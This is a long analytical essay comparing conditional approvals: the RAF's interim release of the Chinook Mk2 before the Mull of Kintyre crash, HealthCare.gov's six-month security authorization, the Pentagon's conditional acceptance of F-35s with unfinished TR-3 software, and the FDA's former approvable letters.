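The two Chinook squadrons introduced the Mk2 differently. 18 Squadron, in Germany, required pilots to fly it for 40 hours before using it on operations, and warned the staff who assigned flights that it might turn down up to half of them. 7 Squadron, which supplied the helicopters for Northern Ireland, was under too much operational pressure to do the same. Many flights there still suited the Mk1 better, partly because its crews could fly in cloud at temperatures down to −6°C.

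The ministry sent a Mk2 to Northern Ireland at the end of May 1994. The night before it arrived, Flight Lieutenant Jonathan Tapper, who would captain its last flight, telephoned a superior to ask for a delay. He said that some time had passed since his training on the Mk2 and that he felt unprepared to fly it. The RAF refused the delay. On 2 June the remaining Mk1 was out of service, so Tapper took the Mk2.

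Sir William Wratten, who then headed the RAF's Strike Command, told Philip and colleagues that he knew of no anxiety among crews, and that any pilot had the authority and the duty to refuse an unsafe aircraft. But aircrew described repeated meetings about the Mk2's problems, including more than one mass briefing. Even if Wratten's rule was sound in principle, it put the whole burden on pilots in a squadron with a "can do" reputation. Tapper had already asked for a delay without success.

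According to Philip and colleagues, the headquarters that assigned the flight probably did not know the Mk2's limits or think the helicopter unsuitable. The crews in Northern Ireland probably knew more about the restrictions than the people who chose their flights, just as only people at lower levels of NASA knew about the waivers there. If the headquarters knew only that the Mk2 was in service, it would have had no reason to ask whether the helicopter was the right aircraft for senior passengers.

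### The crash and its unknown cause

The helicopter, ZD576, was carrying 25 intelligence and security specialists from Northern Ireland to a conference near Inverness. It flew low over the sea towards the Mull, where witnesses reported fog and low cloud, and struck the hillside at about 810 feet. It had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder.

An RAF board of inquiry thought the most probable explanation was that the crew had chosen too slow a climb to clear the high ground, but could not determine a definite cause. Wratten and another senior officer, Sir John Day, still found both pilots "negligent to a gross degree". RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". A Scottish court inquiry in 1996 could not establish the cause either. In 2011 Philip and colleagues recommended setting aside the finding of negligence,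 and the government did so.

Little physical evidence supports the theory that an engine failed. The accident investigator, Tony Cable, found that both engines had been working normally at the time of the crash. He found no sign of a malfunction that could have contributed to it, except possibly in a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground. But fire and repeated impacts had destroyed much of the evidence, and Cable wrote that nobody could dismiss the possibility of an undetected malfunction. The crash can't be used to show that the interim release was unsafe, or that its limits worked.

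The state of the aircraft affected the argument over blame. Philip and colleagues argued that the Mk2's history of unexplained faults and its incomplete manuals increased the doubt about what the crew had faced. The ministry had also made any later accident harder to explain by releasing the helicopter with those questions unresolved.

### How the limits ended

The RAF began easing the icing limit in July 1994, a few weeks after the crash, and eventually reached the target of −6°C. In September 1998, after the manufacturer had updated the FADEC software, the Mk2 received its full Controller Aircraft Release and its maximum weight rose to the design limit of 24.5 tonnes.

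Before the formal change, the RAF had already been "progressively permitting" flights above 18 tonnes. If it did so through proper amendments, it was loosening the limit as evidence came in, which is how an interim release is supposed to work. But it may have made exceptions case by case, which would have weakened the limit without changing the document.

The armed forces minister told Parliament that the weight increase was based on a statistical analysis of the Mk2 in operation. Years of flying had produced evidence that Boscombe Down lacked in 1993, which supports the case for conditional approval. A pass-or-fail decision would have kept the Mk2 out of service until someone found another way to check the software, while the RAF went on sending its Mk1s away. However, the crews and passengers on the flights that produced this evidence faced a risk that nobody had measured.

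Parliament's committees disagreed about how serious the problem had been. In May 1998 the House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that the fleet seemed to be operating reasonably safely and reliably. It was concerned that the FADEC software still lacked final approval, but did not think this raised safety-critical questions. In November 2000 the Public Accounts Committee called the acceptance process flawed and criticised how the ministry had specified, bought and tested the software. It also objected that the problems had emerged late and that there had been no independent verification, and found the ministry's assurances of safety unconvincing.

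The ministry rejected this in March 2001. It replied that the Mk2 had arrived on time and below budget, and had exceeded the RAF's original requirement. The Public Accounts Committee called that reply inadequate, unbalanced and partial. The ministry's points about cost and delivery also didn't address the complaint about unverified software. Philip and colleagues write that aircraft sent for the upgrade did not return to service on schedule, which seems to conflict with the ministry's claim about timing.

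### The families' legal challenge

The Chinook Justice Campaign applied in September 2025 for a judicial review of the government's refusal to order a new inquiry. In June 2026 Sir Liam Fox, the former defence secretary who had commissioned the 2011 review, also called for a new one. West Coast Today's *Former Defence Secretary* quotes Fox's letter saying that information the ministry gave the panel about airworthiness "was not correct". Two panel members, Baroness Liddell and Lord Bruce, have also backed a further investigation. If the ministry did mislead the panel, its account of the interim release and the suspended test flights would need checking again.

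The High Court set a hearing for 14 July 2026 in *Chinook Justice Campaign -v- Secretary of State for Defence* (Butcher, 2026). At the hearing, it refused permission for the case to proceed because the families had brought it too late. The judge did not rule on the strength of their evidence, according to West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on*, and the families said they would go to the European Court of Human Rights. No court has therefore ruled on the meaning of "interim".

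By 10 July the ministry had recalled about 280 files from its archive and examined about 220 of them, and officials said they still planned to look at the aircraft's technical documents more closely. The ministry has almost finished answering 20 of the campaign's 325 questions, according to Head Topics' *MoD Faces Data Privacy Complaint Over Chinook Disaster Disclosure*. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, has told the House of Commons that he will meet the families before Christmas.

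## The six-month security authorization of HealthCare.gov

On 1 October 2013 the US government opened HealthCare.gov, a website for buying health insurance, before anyone had finished testing its security. The security chief of the agency that ran the site had recommended against authorizing it. The approval was temporary, like the Chinook's, but it had an expiry date and a deadline for finishing the tests.

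The site served 34 states that had not set up their own insurance marketplaces under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Applicants entered personal details such as Social Security numbers and wages, and a "data hub" connected the site to other agencies that helped check those details. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), was responsible for the site and built it with contractors.

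### The authority to operate

Before a US federal agency runs an information system, a senior official has to accept its security risk by signing an authority to operate. *Healthcare.Gov* (2014), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes the process at CMS. Independent testers examine the security controls, such as password rules and firewalls, and report the weaknesses they find. The official uses their report, a security plan and a risk assessment to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

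An authority to operate records an authorized official's decision to run a system despite its weaknesses. It doesn't certify that the system is secure, so officials can easily attach conditions about fixing those weaknesses. Under CMS's own guide, though, the decision was close to pass-or-fail. Officials were supposed to deny authorization if any high-risk finding was open, the security assessment was missing, or someone had already exploited a known vulnerability.

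On 3 September 2013, before the main decision, CMS's chief information officer, Tony Trenkle, authorized the parts of the site that handled health and dental plans. Two high-risk findings were open, so under CMS's guide he should not have approved those parts. He made his approval conditional on staff completing a plan to fix the findings. An attachment described the potential of one threat as "limitless", according to Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov launched with security risks, documents show*. CMS officials told GAO that staff could not deal with the findings before the launch, so the agency took those parts offline, and the condition kept an unsafe component out of use.

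### A recommendation to refuse

The eligibility and enrollment module, where people applied for insurance, was the part that had to work on 1 October. MITRE, a contractor, tested it in August and September. Developers were still writing much of the software, so CMS allowed only very limited testing, and faults in the system hampered even that. MITRE had to test different modules in separate environments and never saw the whole system working together. It also did not test the operating systems or network hardware.

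On 20 September Teresa Fryer, the chief information security officer of CMS, recommended that Trenkle deny the authority to operate. She also briefed her counterparts at HHS. She began a memo saying there was "no confidence" that the site would protect personal information, but never finished or sent it. At a hearing in January 2014, published as the House Oversight Committee's *HHS' Own Security Concerns About HealthCare.gov* (2014), she said she was still checking the memo's contents when the decision to go ahead was made.

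Trenkle shared her concerns and did not sign the authorization either. Instead, on 27 September, James Kerr, who oversaw health plan operations, and Henry Chao, Trenkle's deputy, sent a memo to Marilyn Tavenner, the head of CMS. They wrote that testers had only partly completed the security assessment, and that the untested parts left uncertainty "that can be deemed as a high risk", as quoted in CBS News' *HealthCare.gov had "inherent security risks" 4 days before launch*. Tavenner signed a six-month authority to operate.

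Fryer refused to sign the authorization, according to *CMS Officials Launched HealthCare.gov Against Warning of Agency's Top Cybersecurity Official* (2013), a press release from the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority. She then signed a separate acknowledgement of the risk, which did not indicate whether she agreed with the launch.

The table sets out the main conditions and what officials later reported about them. Computerworld gives the fullest account of the first three.

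| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A dedicated security team, reporting to the chief information officer of CMS | In place by mid-November, according to Chao |
| Weekly tests of the network's outer defences, and daily monitoring | Weekly tests under way by mid-November, according to Chao |
| Weekly progress reports from the chief information officer and the security chief | Fryer testified in January that CMS was carrying out the memo's measures as planned |
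| A full security assessment within 60 to 90 days of 1 October | Testers finished an assessment on 18 December, day 78, but covered only one of the three main modules |
| Expiry after six months | In January Fryer said she would recommend a new authorization in March |

These conditions were much easier to check than the Chinook's instruction to land if an engine behaved inexplicably, because the assessment had a deadline and the authorization would lapse unless renewed. But the consequence of missing them was weak, because Tavenner had set them for her own agency and no outside party could withhold payment or permission. She would also have found it hard to switch off a site that millions of people needed.

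The approval would probably have failed OHRP's test for research ethics boards, as the Chinook's did, because the full assessment was supposed to reveal what the risk was. Representative James Lankford made a similar point to Chao at a November 2013 hearing, published as the House Oversight Committee's *Obamacare Implementation* (2014), when he argued that an agency can reduce only the risks it knows about. Chao replied that it can rank possible problems by likelihood and keep testing for them. Weekly tests shorten the time that an unknown flaw stays hidden, but they can't show beforehand that the site is safe enough to open.

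### Who knew what

Chao told congressional investigators that he had not known about the high-risk findings in Trenkle's authorization of 3 September. He called this "disturbing" and said he would have mentioned the findings in the memo to Tavenner. A senior official had therefore recommended the launch without seeing an earlier approval of parts of the same system. The omission probably mattered less than it first seemed, because CMS had taken the affected parts offline.

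It is also unclear whether Tavenner heard that her security chief wanted to refuse the authorization. Chao testified that Trenkle and Fryer had briefed Tavenner on the security risks, but Fryer said that she had never done so. HHS Secretary Kathleen Sebelius later told Congress that nobody had suggested that the risks outweighed the importance of going ahead. If she was right, Fryer's recommendation had not reached her. The top officials at NASA had not known about a launch constraint, whereas Tavenner had a written warning that the testing was incomplete and the uncertainty high, and she signed on that basis.

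Two weeks after the launch, a contractor at Deloitte described the site's approval in an email as a "conditional ATO" that required an end-to-end test before the end of the year. Sebelius told Congress that the site had a temporary authorization until testing was complete. But officials left the conditions out when they reassured the public. On 31 October the White House press secretary, Jay Carney, said that people could trust that the technology behind the application process "has been tested and is secure", although the main test was still to come.

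### The December assessment

Fryer told investigators on 17 December that there had been two new high-risk findings, one from an incident reported in November and one that testers had found within the past day or so. She could not say whether either weakness had existed since the launch. If so, users had been exposed to it for weeks, which is a risk of testing after release. To CMS's credit, it fixed the problems quickly, and the assessment ended on 18 December with no high-risk finding open.

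Fryer then changed her recommendation. She testified in January that the assessment had met all industry standards and had tested the system from end to end in a stable environment. She said she would support a new authorization. ABC News' *Passes Critical Security Tests* (2014) reported her statement that nobody had successfully attacked the site since it opened. The Washington Examiner's *Health care website passed recent security test*, however, reported 13 known cases in which information was exposed or disclosed by accident.

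The absence of a known attack over three and a half months is weak evidence that the launch was safe, because an insecure site can escape attack for that long. Fryer's change of mind is better evidence that the conditions worked. She had opposed the launch because of specific gaps in the testing, and supported renewal once she believed CMS had closed them.

GAO agreed that the December assessment met the memo's timetable but was less satisfied with its scope. The memo had called for a test of all three main modules, and the testers examined only eligibility and enrollment. The other two, for managing insurance plans and payments, were unfinished and had not gone online in October. Leaving them out was sensible because nobody could use them yet, but it meant that CMS had not met the condition as written.

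GAO also disagreed with Fryer about how complete the test of the remaining module was. In its audit, GAO called the December assessment "complete" at one point but elsewhere listed it as partial, because it again left out the operating systems and network hardware. CMS had treated those layers as outside the scope of the test or assumed they were adequate. CMS had tested them separately before the launch, in late 2012 and early 2013, but GAO argued that controls that work in one layer may fail when connected to others. The dispute might have been avoided if the memo had specified which layers a "full" assessment had to include.

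### The dispute over "significant" risk

In September 2014, almost a year after the launch, GAO concluded that CMS had accepted significant risks in authorizing the site and that some weaknesses remained. CMS had not always enforced strong passwords or installed security updates promptly, and some systems behind the site could reach the public internet when they should not have been able to. The backup site for disaster recovery was still not ready. GAO made six recommendations about how CMS managed security and privacy, and 22 more about technical weaknesses.

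Part of the trouble was that no single person was in charge of the controls and responsible for making them consistent across the system. For example, CMS believed that one subcontractor managed the firewall rules, but the task was not in that company's contract, and its staff thought it belonged to someone else. A dedicated team can make sure that staff complete a list of conditions, but it may not notice a job that everyone assumes somebody else is doing.

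HHS accepted all 22 technical recommendations and three of the other six, and partly accepted the rest. It admitted that CMS had taken a risk but objected to the word "significant". It argued that independent testers had examined every piece that went live and left no high-risk finding open. But HHS wrote in the same letter that staff had fixed the findings or had plans to fix them, and any weakness that only had a plan was still unfixed.

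GAO answered that testing each piece could still leave undetected flaws in the complete system. This seems right, and Kerr and Chao had made much the same point in their memo when they called the uncertainty a possible high risk. HHS also disputed GAO's recommendation that CMS do a comprehensive assessment of the marketplace system, saying that it had already tested the parts. GAO still had to ask for this assessment in September 2014, which suggests that the most important condition of the previous September had been met only in a narrow sense.

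### Interim approvals and remediation plans

In January 2014 two Republican members of Congress, Patrick Meehan and Diane Black, asked Tavenner what entitled CMS to issue an "interim authority to operate". In their letter, which Vote Smart (2014) reproduces, they wrote that the White House budget office, which sets security policy for federal agencies, did not recognise this kind of authorization. HHS described the document differently, as an authority to operate that was limited to six months and subject to conditions. The two descriptions differ very little in practice, because an agency that may not issue an interim authorization can apparently get the same result by putting a short time limit on an ordinary one.

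The rules were more lenient about connections between systems. Guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security standards, allowed interim approval of a connection that did not meet all the requirements if the work was too important to delay. CMS gave this interim approval to Mississippi, Oklahoma, Utah and West Virginia, which had not resolved the problems in their applications to connect to the data hub. Such problems included open high-risk findings and the lack of an independent assessment.

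Four states received permission to connect for 60 days, while 38 others received it for three years. Officials said that Trenkle sent each state with a 60-day permission a letter listing the work it had to finish to get the full three years. All four eventually finished the work, and CMS reported that no data had been compromised. GAO does not give completion dates, so the states may have overrun the 60 days. CMS had not refused any state a connection at the launch because it considered connecting all of them critically important, so it probably would not have cut one off for being late.

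Federal agencies also handle smaller security problems by requiring fixes after release. They usually record these in a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known weaknesses and the tasks, resources and dates for fixing them. CMS's *RMH Chapter 4*, a handbook last reviewed in December 2020, gives staff 30 days after an audit or test to write a plan. The deadline for the fix depends on the level of risk.

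| Risk level | Time allowed for the repair |
|---|---|
| Critical | 15 days |
| High | 30 days |
| Moderate | 90 days |
| Low | 365 days |

Each system's security officer maintains the plan and reports progress until the weakness is gone. After 30 days the tracking software locks the milestones, so nobody can quietly move an approaching deadline. This is stricter than the record-keeping at NASA, where staff closed the O-ring problem without the project office's signature.

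But the deadline for repairing a weakness starts to run only when someone records it, so untested software has no repair deadlines and can look better on paper than thoroughly tested software. For HealthCare.gov, the deadline for a full assessment mattered more than any plan to repair known faults, because it required CMS to look for unknown ones.

### If CMS had refused

If Tavenner had followed Fryer's advice, the site would have stayed closed until testers could complete their work, which they did in mid-December, at least to Fryer's satisfaction. The law required the marketplaces to be running by 1 January 2014, so CMS might just have met the legal date. But Lankford said that about five million people had received notices cancelling their insurance, and that those whose policies ended on 31 December had to enroll by 15 December to avoid a gap. If the site had opened on 18 December, they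 would have missed that deadline by three days, unless the government had moved it or offered another way to enroll.

A delay would also have done less harm than CMS expected, because the site barely worked at first. The committee's chairman, Darrell Issa, said it could handle only 1,100 simultaneous users when 250,000 people needed it. Dave Powner of GAO told the November hearing that, with hindsight, a delay would have made sense. Engineers might have finished sooner with the site closed, or taken longer without real users to expose the faults.

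A third option was to open only part of the site at first, as technology companies often do. Frank Baitman, the chief information officer of HHS, had raised this idea on 10 September, though he later stressed that he had offered it for discussion and had not recommended it. Besides its usual advantages, a limited release would have put less load on the system. None of the main conditions in the September memo limited how many people could use the site.

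The record slightly favours conditional approval over refusal. CMS did most of what it had promised, roughly on time, and staff repaired the serious weaknesses that later tests found. But congressional scrutiny gave CMS an unusual incentive to follow through. The January hearing was the House Oversight Committee's twenty-second on the Affordable Care Act, and members of Congress had specifically asked for the results of the assessment. An agency that sets the same conditions for an obscure payroll system may have no one checking whether it meets them.

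## The F-35 fighters accepted with unfinished software

The US Department of Defense could withhold payment and permission from Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35 fighter jet, whereas no outside party could do so when CMS set conditions for HealthCare.gov. In July 2023 the department refused to accept new F-35s because their upgraded computers and software did not work reliably. A year later it began accepting them conditionally, although the software was still too limited for combat, and withheld about $5 million per jet until Lockheed finished the work.

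### The upgrade

The Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office buys the aircraft for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for 19 other countries. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a $1.9 billion upgrade to the jet's main computer, memory and cockpit displays, and their software. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), much of Block 4, a larger modernization that includes new weapons and radar improvements, depends on TR-3.

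TR-3 was due in April 2023, according to Defense One's *The jets were late. Lockheed got on-time bonuses anyway*. At first the software only had to reproduce the older F-35s' capabilities on the new computers. Even so, test pilots found that it did not start up reliably, and it had problems with the radar and cockpit displays on the ground and in flight. The supplier of the main computer also delivered too few units, late and with defects.

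By then Lockheed was already building jets with the new hardware, and they were leaving the factory before anyone had software that could run them properly. FlightGlobal blames the company for starting production before the upgrade was certified for flight. GAO puts more of the blame on the program office, which kept planning for high production rates although TR-3 was not ready.

### A year of refusal

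Lockheed kept building F-35s during the halt and parked them at its plant in Fort Worth, Texas. Neither the company nor the program office would say how many, but sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that there were just over 100 (*F-35 Deliveries Soared to New Record in 2025*).

The refusal put limited financial pressure on Lockheed. During the halt the Pentagon withheld $7 million per jet, out of a price of up to $100 million, according to Defense One's *Lockheed won’t get paid in full yet for upgraded F-35s* (2024). Presumably the government had paid most of the rest while Lockheed was building the aircraft. When deliveries resumed, the amount withheld fell to about $5 million, so accepting a jet conditionally instead of refusing it changed the payment by only about $2 million.

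More pressure might not have helped much anyway. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said, "I don't think Lockheed's trying not to deliver," and pointed out that the company's sales depended on finishing the upgrade. Withholding release works best when a developer could finish sooner by trying harder, and less well when its engineers don't yet know how to make the software stable.

Lockheed eventually got a stable version partly by disabling some combat functions that older F-35s already had, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, the annual assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Officials called the result "truncated" software, and it was good enough for training flights. Lockheed had not met the government's original requirement, but the government lowered it and began accepting jets with the truncated software in July 2024.

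The year-long refusal kept the armed services from accepting jets with software that could not be relied on to start, and by the end of it they had a version that pilots could safely train on. But Lockheed had its own reasons to stabilise the software, and might have done so just as quickly without the refusal. Meanwhile, squadrons in the United States and abroad waited for aircraft. Every F-35 that Lockheed delivered in 2024 was late, by an average of 238 days, compared with 61 days in 2023.

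### Why the Pentagon gave way

Program officials told GAO that leaving potentially more than 100 aircraft at the contractor's facilities was too risky. The military normally spreads its jets over many bases around the world, so that damage at one site affects only a few. GAO called it unique for so many critical aircraft to be waiting for acceptance. Officials also wanted jets for training and argued that a partly capable aircraft was better than none.

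The refusal had created the parking risk because it stopped deliveries but not production. Lockheed builds 156 jets a year at full rate, so if the Pentagon had held out for combat-ready aircraft until June 2026, three years of production would have left more than 450 jets in storage. To keep refusing until the software was ready, the Pentagon would also have had to slow production, which would have hurt suppliers and possibly raised the price of later jets. An approver who can't keep refusing indefinitely will eventually have to accept something, and it helps to decide beforehand what that will be.

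### Jets for training only

The new agreement phased in the jets' capabilities. Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, who headed the program office, promised jets with an "initial training capability" in July and August 2024 and a "robust combat training capability" by the end of August (Defense One, 2024). Full combat capability would follow in 2025. By mid-September the government had accepted 36 jets (Losey, 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*).

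This was a conditional approval. The aircraft could not be used in combat, and the software had to be finished after release. The combat ban was more reliable than most operating limits because it hardly depended on anyone obeying it. An F-35 pilot could not use a combat function that the software did not contain, whereas a Chinook crew could have ignored the ban on flying into freezing cloud.

Lockheed was responsible for meeting the obligation, and GAO describes the tests for it as specific criteria, such as showing that the jet's weapons worked. The consequence of not meeting them was withheld payment. Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's head of acquisition, said, "We will not pay for that which we have not received." The obligation seems to have had no firm deadline. Schmidt's date of 2025 was a plan, and the published terms did not mention any point at which Lockheed would permanently lose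 the withheld money.

Officials were open about the limit, but it was easy to miss. Their term, "combat training capability," did not make clear that the jets could not go into combat. In March 2026 The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026) reported the limit as news, saying it had "discovered a catch" in the cleared backlog. The Pentagon had disclosed it when deliveries resumed, and DOT&E had stated it in the previous year's assessment. If a specialist aviation site could take this for news, most people who heard in 2025 that Lockheed had delivered its parked jets probably did not know it either.

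Program office officials told GAO that the first TR-3 jet was a form of "minimum viable product", a software development term for the simplest version that customers find valuable. GAO disagreed, saying that a minimum viable product has to meet users' essential needs and that this version had left the services with less valuable aircraft for most of the cost.

### How many jets, and what they can do

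GAO counts 174 non-combat-capable TR-3 jets accepted by May 2025, including all of those in long-term storage. DOT&E gives a smaller number for a later date, 158 TR-3 jets by the end of September 2025. Most likely, GAO's figure covers all customers and DOT&E's covers only the US services. Lockheed delivered 110 F-35s worldwide in 2024 and another 80 by May 2025. If all 174 had gone to the United States, the other 19 countries would have received at most 16 jets in 17 months, which is hard to believe. DOT&E also gives its figure in the same sentence as the total for the US services, 812 aircraft of all configurations. If both figures cover the US fleet, almost a fifth of that fleet was not combat-capable.

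The number of stored jets is less certain. The program office said Lockheed had delivered 72 parked aircraft by 1 May 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Lockheed clears F-35s jets over late software improvements* (2025). That figure is well below the "just over 100" that others reported, and may count only jets for the United States.

The combat software planned for 2025 did not arrive that year in a form that the testers accepted. In June 2025 Lockheed's executives said they had finished a combat-capable version, and in September the company said it had completed all the design, building and testing that the TR-3 contract required. But DOT&E wrote that no combat-capable TR-3 jet had reached the US services by the end of that month. The program office had judged the first two versions of the software unsuitable for operational testing, in which military crews try out an aircraft under realistic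 conditions. Those tests would have to wait for a third version, and new sensors that TR-3 also needed were not due until 2026.

These statements can both be true, because a contractor can complete the configurations in its contract before the customer's testers are willing to fly them. CMS and GAO had a similar dispute over what counted as a "full" security assessment. But the F-35 buyer was still holding money when the dispute arose, so Lockheed could not settle it just by announcing that it had finished.

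In June 2026, almost two years after deliveries resumed, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* said the newer jets still could not fly in combat. That month Schmidt's successor, Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, told senators that the programme had delivered 22 Block 4 capabilities and planned six more for the summer. *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (2026) called TR-3 a foundation for further upgrades but gave no date for clearing the jets for combat.

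The Pentagon had also begun accepting F-35s without a radar. Masiello confirmed at the hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026), that the Marine Corps had taken six. The jets were waiting for a new radar that needs a different mounting, so Lockheed could not fit the old one in the meantime. The TR-3 agreement may have made this easier to accept, much as each flight with damaged O-rings made the next one easier for NASA to approve. Or the Pentagon may have preferred accepting jets without radars to leaving more aircraft parked.

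### The effect on readiness

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reported that the share of time in which an F-35 in the US fleet could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in fiscal year 2025. The share in which it could perform all of them fell from 38% to 25%. Air Force officials attributed the decline in 2025 to scarce spare parts, corrosion, and new jets that could not perform missions because of the software delays.

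The conditional acceptance worsened a decline that had already begun. As a rough calculation, if all 158 new jets had been in the fleet for the whole year and none could ever perform all its missions, the older jets would have had a rate of about 31%, against 25% for the whole fleet. The new jets would then account for six points of the 13-point fall since 2021. Their real effect was probably smaller, because many of them arrived during the year. The rate for the Air Force's version of the jet had already dropped from 54% to 36% by the 2024 fiscal year, which ended less than three months after deliveries resumed.

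Part of the effect also comes from how the Pentagon calculates readiness rates, which cover only aircraft that F-35 units possess. A jet parked in Fort Worth did not count, but it lowered the rate as soon as a squadron received it, even though the country had no fewer aircraft able to fight. The new jets may even have helped by taking over training flights from older ones.

But every jet accepted for training also adds to the demand for parts and mechanics. Masiello said the spare parts and repair system was built for 700 to 800 aircraft, while the government had accepted more than 1,300 for all customers. The program office also lists the number of different configurations in service among the causes of poor readiness, since each needs its own maintenance practices and parts.

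Accepting unfinished jets evidently did not stop the United States from fighting with its older, finished ones, which performed well when they got priority. In September 2026 Air Force officials praised the F-35's part in that year's operations against Iran, and Major General Brian Laidlaw said that "when properly resourced" it had kept up high mission-capable rates through long periods of intense combat, according to Military Times' *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (2026).

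### Money held back and money handed over

Withholding payment is supposed to give a developer a reason to finish the work after release, when the approver has little other leverage. In January 2025, about six months after deliveries resumed, the program office decided that Lockheed had met enough of the criteria to reduce the amount withheld per jet by about $1.2 million, to $3.8 million. In July, the office said it was still withholding most of the money and would release it in steps into 2026. Jon Ludwigson, who directs GAO's work on the F-35, told Bloomberg it was good that the program was holding money back until each aircraft had the complete upgrade.

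The arrangement protected the Pentagon, which did not pay full price for incomplete jets and released money for progress it could check. But the $5 million withheld per jet may have been too little, since it was only about a twentieth of the price of an aircraft that could not do its main job.

It is harder to show that withholding the money made Lockheed finish sooner. The combat software missed its planned date by at least several months, and by much longer if the magazine's account of June 2026 is right. FlightGlobal reported that Lockheed would eventually get the withheld money back, so the penalty for being late was mainly the cost of waiting for it. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting a year for $5 million costs $250,000, which is very little compared with the price of an F-35. The total withheld was more substantial. At $3.8 million per jet, it would be about $660 million for the 174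 jets accepted by May 2025, which Lockheed would certainly want to collect.

The program office also weakened the message by giving Lockheed other money it had not earned. The contract for the affected jets included a bonus for delivering on time. When it became clear that Lockheed would lose nearly all of this bonus because of TR-3, the office changed the contract. GAO found that the office redirected more than $100 million of the unearned fees to improving the company's software laboratories, and more than $100 million to repairs, TR-3 hardware and test equipment, and the late sensors. GAO called this a second chance to earn the fees, and said taxpayers would have saved millions of dollars if the office had kept them.

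The decision has a reasonable defence. If Kendall was right that Lockheed was already trying to deliver, it may have lacked laboratories more than motivation, and better laboratories would do more good than a penalty. But the office could have made the same investment without taking the money from a bonus for punctuality. A contractor that sees a missed target turn into a new agreement has less reason to take the next target seriously. The terms were already generous before this change, since on earlier batches Lockheed could deliver a jet up to 60 days late and still collect part of its on-time fee.

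The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to reconsider its use of such fees, but named no new steps. Masiello told senators in June 2026 that contract revisions with "meaningful incentives and penalties" were coming. In October the department and Lockheed agreed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more F-35s, but the deal still needs approval and money from Congress. A Pentagon official said the deal tied financial incentives to actual performance, but neither side described those incentives (Military Times, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*, 2026). A guaranteed ten-year purchase would help suppliers plan, but it would also make another refusal of deliveries more expensive.

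### Hundreds of standing exceptions

The F-35 programme accepted aircraft that did not fully meet their contract specifications long before TR-3. Lockheed can file a "major variance request" asking the government to accept such a jet. Each accepted request is a waiver, and it usually also creates a post-release obligation, because the program office says it plans to resolve all the variances. Lockheed has delivered every batch of F-35s with such variances, and since 2018 aircraft have averaged about 40 each.

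In March 2025, 475 of the 830 separate variances were still open, some after 15 years. Tests that simulate years of use revealed many of them. Some parts cracked, corroded or worked loose earlier than expected, or would need replacing before the required 8,000 flight hours. Program officials blamed the decision to build the jets while still developing them. That decision also put TR-3 hardware in new aircraft before its software was ready.

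Officials told GAO that most of the variances were low-risk and that all had closure plans, but they could not produce data to support this or give planned closure dates. Their database showed whether a variance was open, but not its risk, its closure plan, or the cost and time needed to fix it. Those details were in hundreds of separate documents that nobody had compiled. The database also contained duplicates and misspellings. CMS's handbook, by contrast, requires a dated plan for every known security weakness and locks the dates after 30 days.

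A fault may remain on some aircraft after its variance is closed. The program office closes a variance once Lockheed has put the fix into production and started installing it on delivered aircraft, so some jets may still be waiting for the repair. The office can also close a variance by accepting the fault in return for something else, such as a lower price. That bargain is legitimate, but counting every closed variance as a fixed fault would overestimate the condition of the aircraft.

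Most of these faults may well be as minor as officials say, in which case refusing every imperfect jet would have been foolish. But without a usable record, nobody can tell how much risk hundreds of individually tolerable exceptions add up to. TR-3 got far more attention because several million dollars per aircraft depended on meeting its criteria, and because more than 100 parked jets were hard to overlook. A part that will wear out early is easier to miss and has no such money tied to it. In June 2025 the programme asked for over $283 million, partly to correct some of the faults behind the variances. The Pentagon only partly accepted GAO's recommendation to set up a proper tracking system, and said it would review the options.

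## US drug approval: an abolished middle letter and trials owed after approval

The F-35 program office could not say when it would close hundreds of open variances. Records are better for the trials that drug companies owe after approval in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, sets dates for these trials, and researchers have counted how many were late. Until 2008, the FDA also had a middle verdict, which separated the applications it turned down that were close to approval from those that were not.

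### The approvable letter

Under the old system, FDA ended a review by sending the company one of three letters. An approval letter allowed the company to sell the drug. An "approvable" letter meant the application substantially met the requirements, and FDA could approve it if the company supplied more information or agreed to specific conditions, such as changes to the label. A "not approvable" letter meant FDA had found one of the legal grounds for refusal. FDA (2008) compares the letters in the final rule that abolished the second and third.

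The approvable letter was a middle verdict but not a conditional approval. The company had to meet all the conditions and wait for another decision before it could sell the drug, whereas a British team with an amber rating did not have to wait for another decision. Until then, the letter had the same effect for patients as a rejection, because the drug was not on sale.

The two refusal letters were supposed to show how much work was left, but over time FDA used them inconsistently. In *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug; Complete Response Letter* (2004), the proposal that led to the final rule, FDA admitted that the distinction had become "somewhat blurred". If a company lacked a second study showing that its drug worked, FDA sometimes sent a not approvable letter and sometimes an approvable letter asking for more evidence. An approvable letter could therefore mean a small label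 change or something much more substantial. FDA also later approved many drugs that it had first called not approvable.

On 11 August 2008, FDA replaced both earlier letters with a single "complete response" letter, which means that the agency has finished reviewing the application and will not approve it in its present form. The name is not much clearer than the ones it replaced, and in cancer medicine the same phrase means that every sign of a tumour has disappeared.

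FDA gave two main reasons for the change. It wanted a more consistent and neutral way to turn down an application, with "no implication as to the ultimate approvability of the application". It had also promised the change to the drug industry years earlier, in an agreement under which companies pay fees for reviews and FDA works to deadlines. FDA had used the single letter for biological products such as vaccines since 1998, according to its *Questions and Answers Regarding the Complete Response Letter Rule*.

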